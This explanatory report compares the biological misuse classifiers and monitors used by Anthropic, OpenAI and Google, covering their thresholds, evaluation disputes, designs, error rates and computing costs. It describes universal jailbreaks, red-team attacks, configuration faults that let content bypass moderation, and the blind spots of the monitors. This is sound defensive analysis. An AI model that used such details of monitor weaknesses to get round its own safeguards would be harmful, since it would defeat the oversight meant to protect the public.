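# Biological misuse classifiers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google: what they cost and how well they work

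## Why three firms put biological safeguards on their models in 2025

Biological misuse classifiers are automated systems that monitor conversations with an AI model and block content that could help someone make a biological weapon. They are among the extra safeguards against biological misuse that Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) each put on a model released between May and August 2025. Each firm described the step as a precaution, and none claimed to have shown that its model could help a beginner build a weapon.

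### The threat model

Large language models learn biology from the scientific papers, online discussions and other text they are trained on. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate science and weapons. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI noted that a model able to reason over biological data and guide laboratory experiments could speed up vaccine design but also help people with minimal expertise recreate a known biological threat.

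Libraries and search engines also hold dual-use knowledge, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a capable model can offer more help. The internet is full of contradictory information, the firm argued, and a website cannot help a person whose procedure has just gone wrong, whereas a model can assist throughout. Anthropic singled out biology among the ways to misuse a model because a virus can spread far beyond the place of an attack, and because cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and common laboratory equipment have lowered the material obstacles. It still classed the danger as one of low probability and high impact, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large it was.

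The worry is about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other tools, such as internet search, would give. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost none. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the firm was mainly concerned with "novice uplift". It was more worried that beginners would copy threats experts already understood than that a model would invent new ones.

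Anthropic asked specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere how such a beginner would use a model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they said that the work demands a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and tends to contain one or more bottleneck steps. A person without training would therefore need help repeatedly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) roughly estimates that this would take dozens of queries over weeks or months.

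OpenAI reached much the same estimate by a different method, described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied a product release. With outside experts, it mapped the stages an attacker would have to complete. It marked a step as critical if failure there would stop or badly delay the attacker, if the step recurred across different kinds of attacker, and if AI could play a central part in it. The exercise suggested that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently for weeks or months. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also expected a long project with many interactions. It was hopeful about this in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), because a firm has more chances to notice an attacker who has to come back more often.

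Anthropic expected misuse to be a long project, so it aimed to stop a model from giving long chains of connected help, not single, commonly available facts. The firm admitted that this assumption could be wrong, because a beginner might obtain a useful plan in one short session and carry it out over months without going back to the model. Anthropic thought such cases less likely and "provisionally" excluded them from its main analysis, but conceded that its protection against them was weaker.

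### Why training a model to refuse was not enough

Before 2025, developers usually relied on training the model itself to decline dangerous requests. People got around this training with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give content its safeguards should block. The firms worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. They reasoned that an attacker would need dozens of answers, so a jailbreak that works for one question would be of little use. Anthropic was concerned only with universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers accurate and detailed, because many jailbreaks also make a model less competent.

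Refusal training had a poor record against universal jailbreaks. Anthropic recalled that when it first committed to stricter protection, such jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". OpenAI's figures from July 2025 show that training had improved but still fell short. On prompts collected from experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) with doctorates relevant to biosafety, its new model answered safely 87.9 per cent of the time with training alone, against 77.9 per cent for the older o4-mini. The new model reached 96.9 per cent on a filtered set of risky prompts resembling ordinary traffic.

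The red-teamers designed their prompts to be hard, so the model's unsafe answers to roughly one in eight of them don't show how often it would answer unsafely in everyday use. But a determined attacker would also write hard prompts, and would have weeks to do it. OpenAI therefore wrote that it did not rely on training alone, and added automated monitors that check conversations as they happen. Anthropic did the same with its classifiers, and Google added what it called system-level interventions.

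### Three thresholds and the models that triggered them

Each firm had already published a policy that sets out capability levels and the protections required at each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) calls the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons CBRN-3. A model crosses it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, produce or deploy them. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering would count as a basic background. The protections required at this threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), cover both misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make it up.

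Anthropic said its policy requires the stricter protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the firm has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on proxy tasks related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released it under the stricter protections, called ASL-3, making it the first model to carry them. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it wanted the protections working before it needed them and expected to need practice in refining them. It also reserved the right to drop them if later tests placed the model below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation, stayed under the older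 protections.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, set the company's threshold at High capability. A model reaches this level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough for them to make a biological or chemical threat that is already known. OpenAI counts as a novice any person with basic technical training in a relevant field. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the exact wording. On 18 June OpenAI warned that coming models would reach High. By then it had put early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3, which it rated below that level.

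ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, was the first launch OpenAI treated as High, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The system browses the web, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI said that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models had been on the cusp of High and that a series of small gains could take a model past the threshold. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

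The test results behind that decision were mixed. SecureBio gave the system ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards and judged that it could substantially help users, mainly graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors in its answers that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

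Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the firm adds mitigations, and sets lower alert thresholds to give early warning. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel, was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, according to its model card of 1 August 2025. A model reaches that level if it can significantly help an actor with few resources, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios and judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages, but its answers did not consistently get a person past every bottleneck. Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level,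 said that it needed to study the matter further, and released the model with mitigations.

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, Google DeepMind stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think did not reach the critical level. By then it had also changed the definition, in an update announced in September that sharpened the levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new CBRN level depends on whether help to actors with low to medium resources would produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under the new framework Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it outscored Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. Google regards the new framework as better calibrated to real harm. That may be right, but because the framework changed, the two results do not show a fall in capability. Google still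 kept mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro.

The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, Anthropic counts harm beyond what the tools of 2023 would have allowed, and Google, in its model card, compares a model with a world in which the attacker uses no generative AI. None of these baselines includes rival firms' current models, so a firm that applies its own definition strictly cannot excuse a model by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives the same help.

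### The dispute over the evaluations

Three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, examined whether tests of this kind could support such decisions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight developers had published about their evaluations and found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Among the other four, the most common publicly described tests were sets of questions that a computer can mark, and models had already come close to perfect scores on most of them. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because the questions leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult.

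They made a partial exception for the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure practical troubleshooting. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, so a higher score from a model is hard to dismiss.

Ho and Berg complained that other evaluations were too opaque to judge. Anthropic had run a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with and without the model, and had set a fivefold improvement as the threshold for significant additional risk. The group without the model scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold improvement would be 125 per cent, and Anthropic had not explained whether a score above 100 was possible. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous details out of circulation, but doubted that it explained gaps like this one. They also pointed out that a developer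 has a reason to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra safety work.

Sceptics of the whole scenario object that making a virus takes tacit knowledge, the manual skill people acquire only through practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg agreed that the existing tests barely addressed either objection. They thought the first somewhat overstated, because expert virologists do not rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and noted that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that models enable amateurs, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 because the evidence could not rule out the danger either.

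That verdict is persuasive if one accepts a rule that requires proof that a model is safe. Someone who wants evidence of danger before accepting restrictions will find little in the 2025 record, and Anthropic itself called the risk "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

Later evidence has narrowed the disagreement only a little. In September 2025 Anthropic gave a fuller account of its planning trials, in which participants had up to two days and biodefence experts graded their plans. Participants who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and made substantially fewer critical errors. But writing a plan is still far from carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's one laboratory pilot, in 2024, had eight participants and basic protocols, and found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the group without Claude.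 Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than sceptics suppose, though eight people are too few to settle the question. Google's November report also drew on preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, and counted an external uplift trial among the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give significant help in its reference scenarios.

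The models' capabilities have kept rising. Within a year, Claude went from below the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably above it. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in June, described biological capabilities as improving rapidly and spreading across science. Two months earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery research. Google's position had changed less. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July that Google's models had still not reached a critical capability level and that the firm would not launch a model that had reached one without the appropriate mitigations (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

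Such promises are easier to keep when they demand little. Classifiers use computing power on every conversation they check and sometimes block biologists doing ordinary work, and staff must vet researchers for exemptions. OpenAI had warned that a High rating could mean delaying a release or limiting who may use a model, "even if it disappoints users", and disappointed users can go to a competitor. A firm that accepts these burdens over time gives better evidence of its intentions than a published policy does, although the burdens may be lighter, or the protection weaker, than they appear. It is therefore unclear whether the safeguards show that safety practice became stricter under competition.

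## How the classifiers work at each firm

The weight of these burdens depends on how much of each conversation a firm checks, what it blocks and what it does afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained their systems in enough detail to trace a request through them, but Google's system is harder to reconstruct.

### How Anthropic turns written rules into a classifier

Anthropic published its method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025), four months before it released Claude Opus 4. The method starts from a constitution, a set of rules in plain language that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. The paper's example for chemical weapons permits lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry, but restricts content on acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of controlled chemicals. The researchers considered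 the permitted categories essential because they limit refusals of harmless requests.

The constitution for Claude Opus 4's classifiers divided uses into three classes: prohibited, potentially permissible but also relevant to Anthropic's threat model, and clearly permissible. Dual-use biology belongs in the middle class, which could include much of biologists' research. Anthropic wrote that the finished classifiers block harmful interactions and allow permitted ones, which leaves open how they treat the middle class.

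A classifier learns from labelled examples. To produce them, the researchers had a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, write requests covering every category of the constitution. The same model then wrote harmful and harmless answers to each request, and another model removed accidental refusals. To vary the examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased them, changed the standing instructions around them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. They also gave the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it for new ones, including some that run over a long conversation. Finally, they added a large amount of harmless text from outside contractors, not from customers' conversations.

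This method makes the classifiers quick to change. If staff learn of a new danger, they can rewrite a category and generate fresh examples without waiting for real attempts at misuse. But the training covers only the misuse that the rules describe or the generating model happens to produce. A real attacker may do something else, so Anthropic also retrains its classifiers on jailbreaks that people report.

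Anthropic makes each classifier by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on the labelled examples. The researchers first tried giving a general model written instructions for judging content. They preferred fine-tuning because they could train away weaknesses systematically and a model specialised for one task needs less computation.

### The two classifiers and the threshold

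Anthropic's 2025 design uses two classifiers. The first checks the user's input. The system places the whole input inside a template that describes the task, and the classifier gives its verdict by predicting the next piece of text. Anthropic also trained it to block requests that seem designed to slip a disguised answer past the second classifier.

The second classifier checks the model's answer. Chat products display an answer as the model generates it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and users would notice the delay if the system held back the whole answer for checking. The output classifier therefore scores the answer at every token, estimating from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer, but it cannot take back text that has already appeared.

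The training objective explains how a classifier can score an unfinished answer. Suppose an answer has T tokens and a label y, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is not. After the first T′ tokens, the classifier gives an estimate p(T′) that y is 1. Training then minimises this quantity:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum, for T′ from 1 to T, of cross-entropy(y, p(T′))

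Cross-entropy is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. The label for the whole answer applies at every position, so a low score early in a harmful answer raises the loss, which trains the classifier to recognise harmful answers as early as possible. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, measures how well the underlying model still predicts ordinary text. The researchers included this loss to keep the model from fitting the training examples too closely.

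Sharma and colleagues described two ways to calculate the estimate. One uses each token's score on its own, which makes training stable. The other uses the highest score so far, which matches what happens in a live product. For example, if the threshold is 0.7 and four successive tokens score 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the answer stops at the third token, so the low fourth score never matters. They found that training on the highest score so far improved performance, although the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token in each example.

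A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more legitimate ones, and a higher threshold stops fewer of both. No threshold stops every harmful answer and lets every legitimate one through, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words.

### What Anthropic deployed in May 2025

Anthropic's first deployed classifiers, on Claude Opus 4, covered only biological weapons, though its policy threshold was broader. Anthropic said it was considering extending them to some of the other threats included in the threshold.

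The deployed classifiers were also smaller than the research versions. Anthropic said it had set a lower target for false positives too, and warned that the deployed system might be less robust than its earlier red-teaming suggested. The earlier public challenge tested classifiers for chemical weapons, so its results concerned a different subject as well as a different system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the sizes by describing a system of the same generation. Its input classifier was a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its output classifier was smaller still.

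These reductions are expected when a research system has to run on every conversation without driving away paying customers, so the strongest results from the research phase don't measure how well the product works. Anthropic was open about this and ran further tests on the versions it planned to release.

Anthropic applied the classifiers in the same way wherever customers could reach the model, including on other companies' platforms. If the output classifier stopped working, the model was supposed to return an error. If it answered harmful questions instead, Anthropic would treat the outage as somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, but worse. It expected such failures to be rare.

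### The layers around Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic added the classifiers to its older protections. It still trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker had to get past both that training and the classifiers.

After a conversation ends, Anthropic runs a slower check that it calls offline monitoring. Because no user is waiting for the result, this check can use more computation, and its classifiers are more powerful than the live ones. Staff can use the results to find jailbreaks in use, estimate how often the live classifiers fail, and measure how often they block legitimate work. Privacy rules and data retention limits restrict what the firm can examine. Offline monitoring cannot stop the answer it flags, but under Anthropic's threat model an attacker needs help for weeks, so the firm can close a gap before the attacker has finished.

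Anthropic also pays outside threat intelligence companies to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and leaked API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. Keys belonging to organisations exempt from the classifiers are a particular concern, since a thief could use one to avoid the blocks altogether. Anthropic's bounty programme pays people who find and report universal jailbreaks.

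Anthropic's response to a jailbreak depends on how widely known the method is, how well it preserves the model's abilities, how much effort a fix needs and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. In one remedy, called jailbreak proliferation, a language model writes many variations on the reported attack, and Anthropic uses them to train a classifier that blocks similar inputs. The firm said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. Fixing a basic design flaw could take weeks or months, because staff might need to build a new kind of defence.

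Anthropic uses these layers because it expects some attacks to succeed. It predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on one day out of every five to ten, or less often. An attacker who relied on public jailbreaks would then lose access on most days and need a new method each time. The prediction is the firm's own judgement, made at the time of release. Anthropic also considered it unlikely that an attacker would find a jailbreak and keep it secret, or buy one on a black market, without the firm or other jailbreak hunters discovering it first.

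Anthropic promised to reassess the safeguards at least once a year. It also promised that if a change seriously weakened its argument for them, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, would investigate within 30 days. It listed examples of possible remedies but did not commit to any of them.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also began with written categories. In the safety document for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI divided biological content into three main groups:

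- Biological weaponisation is help with weapons processes that are "unlikely to have any legitimate use".
- High-risk dual-use biology is any assistance that gives meaningful uplift in designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. It includes work on vaccines and medicines.
- Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that would not directly equip someone to do laboratory work or obtain materials.

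OpenAI used these categories to train the model and to build the monitors around it. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The dual-use rule affects legitimate researchers by design, and OpenAI planned to relax it for vetted customers.

The monitoring system has two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that detects whether content concerns biology. If it does, the system passes the content to the second tier, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before giving a result. The reasoning model assigns the response to a category, or to none, and that result determines whether the system shows the response to the user. Most conversations have nothing to do with biology, so the slower model runs on only a small share of them.

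The system runs on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and checks the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer in each turn. The tool calls matter because the agent browses the web and runs code, so dangerous content could come from a web page as well as from the model.

OpenAI published figures for both tiers. Recall is the share of relevant content that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of what it flags that is relevant.

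| Tier | What it has to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast topic classifier | Biology, as opposed to other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or dual-use content that gives uplift, as opposed to other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI measured the two recall figures on different material, so multiplying them to get a combined figure of about 80 per cent would be misleading. It tested the topic classifier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels, and had set the threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples labelled by biology experts. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others lay on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. The monitor would probably do better on a random sample of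 biology questions. Its performance against a skilled attacker is harder to estimate, because new attacks may differ from those in the test.

If the topic classifier mistakes another subject for biology, the system does some extra computation and the user may never notice. But the reasoning monitor never checks biology content that the classifier misses, so OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly everything. A wrong flag from the reasoning monitor blocks a legitimate answer, and about a third of its flags on the hard test set were wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had prioritized high recall and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes prevent safe uses.

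### Bans and the extension to GPT-5

OpenAI also acts against accounts, because a person can try again after an answer is blocked. Automated systems scan conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat, and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, examine suspicious cases. OpenAI can ban the user, takes measures against people who return under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

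OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-teaming traffic. Every active red-teamer in that period entered the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test shows that the process catches people who attack the system intensively, but it is weaker evidence that the process would catch a careful attacker who spreads a few ambiguous questions over several months.

Account bans make jailbreaks harder to develop as well as to use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began searching for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), attacks on the full system eventually required sophisticated techniques, and the institute triggered many flags while developing them. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute's testers. An ordinary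 attacker who triggered as many flags would probably have been banned before finishing. The testing also found configuration faults that let some content bypass moderation, and OpenAI fixed them.

In August 2025 OpenAI extended the system to all traffic to the reasoning versions of GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-pro and gpt-5-thinking-mini). OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent without retesting them, so the recall figures in the GPT-5 system card are the July figures. Those figures might not apply if GPT-5 phrased dangerous content differently from the earlier model. OpenAI did commission new red-teaming of the complete GPT-5 system, which is a better guide to how the parts work together.

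GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High in biology that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models. This made account enforcement harder, because a dangerous question might come from a developer's customer without the developer knowing. OpenAI therefore introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each of their users. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer use the identifier, and it may withdraw access if the developer declines.

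OpenAI may withhold the model's output from a flagged user until the monitor has checked it. In other cases it may run the monitor while the model is writing and interrupt the answer. It can then ban the individual user without cutting off the developer's whole business. OpenAI also screens output for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data, and it may ask developers for payment or identity information before giving them access.

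OpenAI acknowledged that some prohibited information might appear briefly in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in the display of an agent's work, even when the system blocks the final answer. The company judged these fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm.

### Google's system-level interventions

In August 2025, Google added protection to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that it called "system-level interventions". The term could cover a classifier like Anthropic's, a monitor like OpenAI's, a review of accounts or some combination. From the term alone, readers cannot tell whether Google checks requests, answers or both, what triggers a block, what the user sees when one occurs, or how the protection's performance compares with OpenAI's recall rates.

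Google hopes that a long project would give it more chances to notice an attacker. A filter that checks each answer separately also gets another chance to catch the attacker with each attempt, but identifying someone who keeps coming back requires linking conversations, for example through a record of flags on an account. This suggests that Google relies at least partly on monitoring over time, though that is an inference from its argument and does not show how any such monitoring works.

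Google kept mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro although the model was below even the alert threshold, which suggests some willingness to keep safeguards that its policy did not strictly require. But the decision is hard to assess without knowing what the mitigations were, since they could have been anything from a light filter to a strict one.

### The three designs compared

The table compares the systems as they stood in 2025.

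| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 reasoning models | Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm screens | The user's input and the model's output, for content related to biological weapons | User messages, calls to outside tools and final output, first for biology and then for dangerous biology | The term "system-level interventions" does not specify this |
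| What triggers a block | A score above the threshold, either on the input or at any token of the output | The reasoning monitor's finding that a response contains weaponisation help or dual-use content that gives uplift | Unclear from the same term |
| What the user sees | No answer, or an answer that stops partway | A withheld or interrupted answer, and possibly a ban | Unclear from the same term |
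| What the firm has published | The training method, an example constitution and a redacted report on the safeguards | Definitions of the categories, recall and precision for both tiers, and the steps for enforcement | Capability levels, results of capability tests and a general description of mitigations |

Anthropic's output classifier gives an answer a numerical score, which is fast enough to update at every token. OpenAI's second tier assigns content to a category after a reasoning step, which is slower but can take more of the context into account. Because OpenAI applies that step only to biology, it can use a more elaborate check than a firm that runs the same classifier on everything.

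Anthropic described blocking "a narrow class of harmful information", while OpenAI's rule against detailed dual-use help explicitly covers work on vaccines and medicines. OpenAI's policy therefore looks broader as written, but its system may not have blocked more biologists, because that also depends on where each firm set its thresholds and how its classifiers handled borderline questions.

Anthropic explained how it builds a classifier, so other researchers can try the method. OpenAI said less about how it trained its monitors but gave error rates for each of them. Both firms kept fuller internal versions of their safeguards reports and withheld some details that might help an attacker. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't fully judge either system and must rely on the firms' own accounts and on the few testers who had closer access.

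### Changes since 2025

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published a design that replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request. It reduces computing costs by first screening traffic with checks that need less computation. These include probes, very small classifiers that use the numerical values a model produces internally as it writes. The researchers ran the complete system on live traffic in shadow mode, which records what a system would have blocked without affecting users.

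In July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, two models in its GPT-5.6 family. These classifiers similarly use a model's internal values and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also described automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. These help when a person asks a series of questions that each look harmless, which a check on a single exchange could miss.

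According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the activation classifiers pause the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it, and the two-tier monitor remains in place behind them. This is a vendor's summary, so it carries less weight than OpenAI's own description. In August 2026 OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and of Luna, another model in the family, treated both as High in biology and applied the same safeguards. The 2025 recall figures therefore describe an earlier system.

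The move to internal values was gradual. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues noted that the examples generated from a constitution could also train probes. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report listed classifiers that read the model's internals among the defences the firm might add if jailbreaks became too common. By mid-2026, researchers at one firm had tested such a classifier on live traffic, and another firm had put one into its products.

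Google's clearest change by the end of 2025 was redefining its thresholds. In July 2026, Helen King made a promise about when the firm would act on models at a critical level, but she did not specify what form the safeguards would take.

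## What the classifiers cost to run

Most of the classifiers described so far are themselves language models, so a firm that uses them pays to run two or three models on a conversation instead of one. The usual measure is compute overhead, which is the cost of running the classifiers as a percentage of the cost of running the model alone. If a firm spends $100 answering a batch of questions and $5 checking them, the overhead is 5 per cent. Some published figures instead give the checks' share of the total bill, which in this example is 4.8 per cent. The gap between the two measures grows as checking gets more expensive. If the checks cost $25, the overhead is 25 per cent and their share of the bill is 20 per cent.

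The delay a classifier causes is separate from the amount of computation it uses. A check that runs while the model writes may use a lot of computation without making the user wait, while a check that uses little computation but waits for the finished answer can make a chat product feel slow. Sharma and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's first classifiers, therefore required both a reasonable running cost and a short wait for the first word. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company sometimes runs its slower reasoning monitor in the background, so the user does not wait and the company can still intervene.

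The overhead percentage also excludes the cost of engineering. A firm pays staff to build and test each new version of a classifier, however many conversations it checks. The percentage also excludes sales lost when a classifier blocks a customer's legitimate question and the customer takes the work to a competitor.

### The 23.7 per cent estimate

The best-known figure is the 23.7 per cent overhead reported in Sharma and colleagues' January 2025 paper. In the system they tested, two classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku monitored a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), for content about chemical weapons.

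The researchers estimated the classifiers' cost from token counts rather than by measuring computing use. They counted the tokens in 1,000 exchanges drawn at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Inputs averaged about 19,323 tokens and answers about 607. The researchers then priced those tokens at the rates Anthropic charges developers for each model and compared the classifiers' cost with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

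Almost all of the classifiers' running cost came from reading text. The input classifier reads the whole input and writes a single token to classify it, and the output classifier reads the answer and writes nothing. Inputs were about 32 times as long as answers, so the input classifier did roughly 97 per cent of the reading. The percentage overhead therefore depends heavily on the traffic, and would be different if users sent short questions and got long answers.

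List prices are an imperfect measure of computation because they include a profit margin. If Anthropic earned a different margin on Haiku than on Sonnet, the ratio of their prices would differ from the ratio of computation. To simplify the estimate, the researchers also assumed that the system stored the classifiers' fixed instructions instead of processing them again each time, and that the output classifier read each finished answer once instead of checking it token by token as it was written.

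Even so, 23.7 per cent was the lowest overhead of any classifier system in the comparison. The other systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model being guarded, as its own classifier, with written instructions but no special training, so the classifier was as large as the model it checked. In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind estimated that using a monitor as capable as the main model to check every interaction could double serving costs.

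A firm could cut costs further with an even smaller classifier, but it would lose some protection. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate.

The estimate describes a research system, not the smaller biological classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May 2025. The prototype that Anthropic opened to outside attackers also differed, with larger classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has nevertheless used the estimate as the cost of its first generation. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the firm's plain-language account of its newer system, reports a 23.7 per cent increase in compute costs and adds that this made the models more expensive to use. Cunningham and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who designed the newer system, wrote that the old system's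 cost and refusals had limited how far the firm could deploy it.

### Reading the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues first made a change that raised the cost. The older output classifier checked only the answer, and a disguised answer could look harmless without the question. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which processes the request and then checks the answer in batches of tokens, in the context of the request. It stores its earlier computation, so it does not reprocess the request for each batch.

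The exchange classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Both systems used a model of Haiku's size to read requests, but the old pair used a smaller model to read answers. The 50 per cent increase reported in Anthropic's plain-language account applies to the compute used by the safeguards, not the compute used to run Claude. Testers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt against the exchange classifier as against the old pair.

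### Putting a cheap model in front of an expensive one

To bring the cost back down, the researchers used a cascade. Like OpenAI's two-tier monitor, it runs a cheap classifier on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first flags. The average cost per exchange is then:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of traffic that the cheap one passes on.

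A false alarm at the first stage only adds computation, as with OpenAI's topic classifier. The researchers therefore set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from their internal red-teaming, and a weaker model is adequate for this.

In the paper's system, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one, a fine-tuned version of the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The cheap classifier passed about 10 per cent of traffic to the expensive one. If running the expensive classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs 0.333 for the cheap classifier plus 0.1 for the expensive one, or 0.433 in total. The cheap classifier therefore accounts for 77 per cent of the cost, the same share the paper gives.

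The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. By themselves, the newer model and a more efficient way of running it cut the cost threefold. By the calculation above, the cascade should have cut it by a further factor of 2.3, for a combined saving of nearly seven times, so the paper's rounded figures don't fit together exactly. Even so, once few exchanges reached the expensive classifier, most of the money went on the cheap one, so any further saving had to come from there.

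### Linear probes

The researchers replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, the simplest kind. The probe uses the main model's activations, internal values that the model normally discards after choosing the next token. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the sum into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes little extra computation because the main model has already processed the text.

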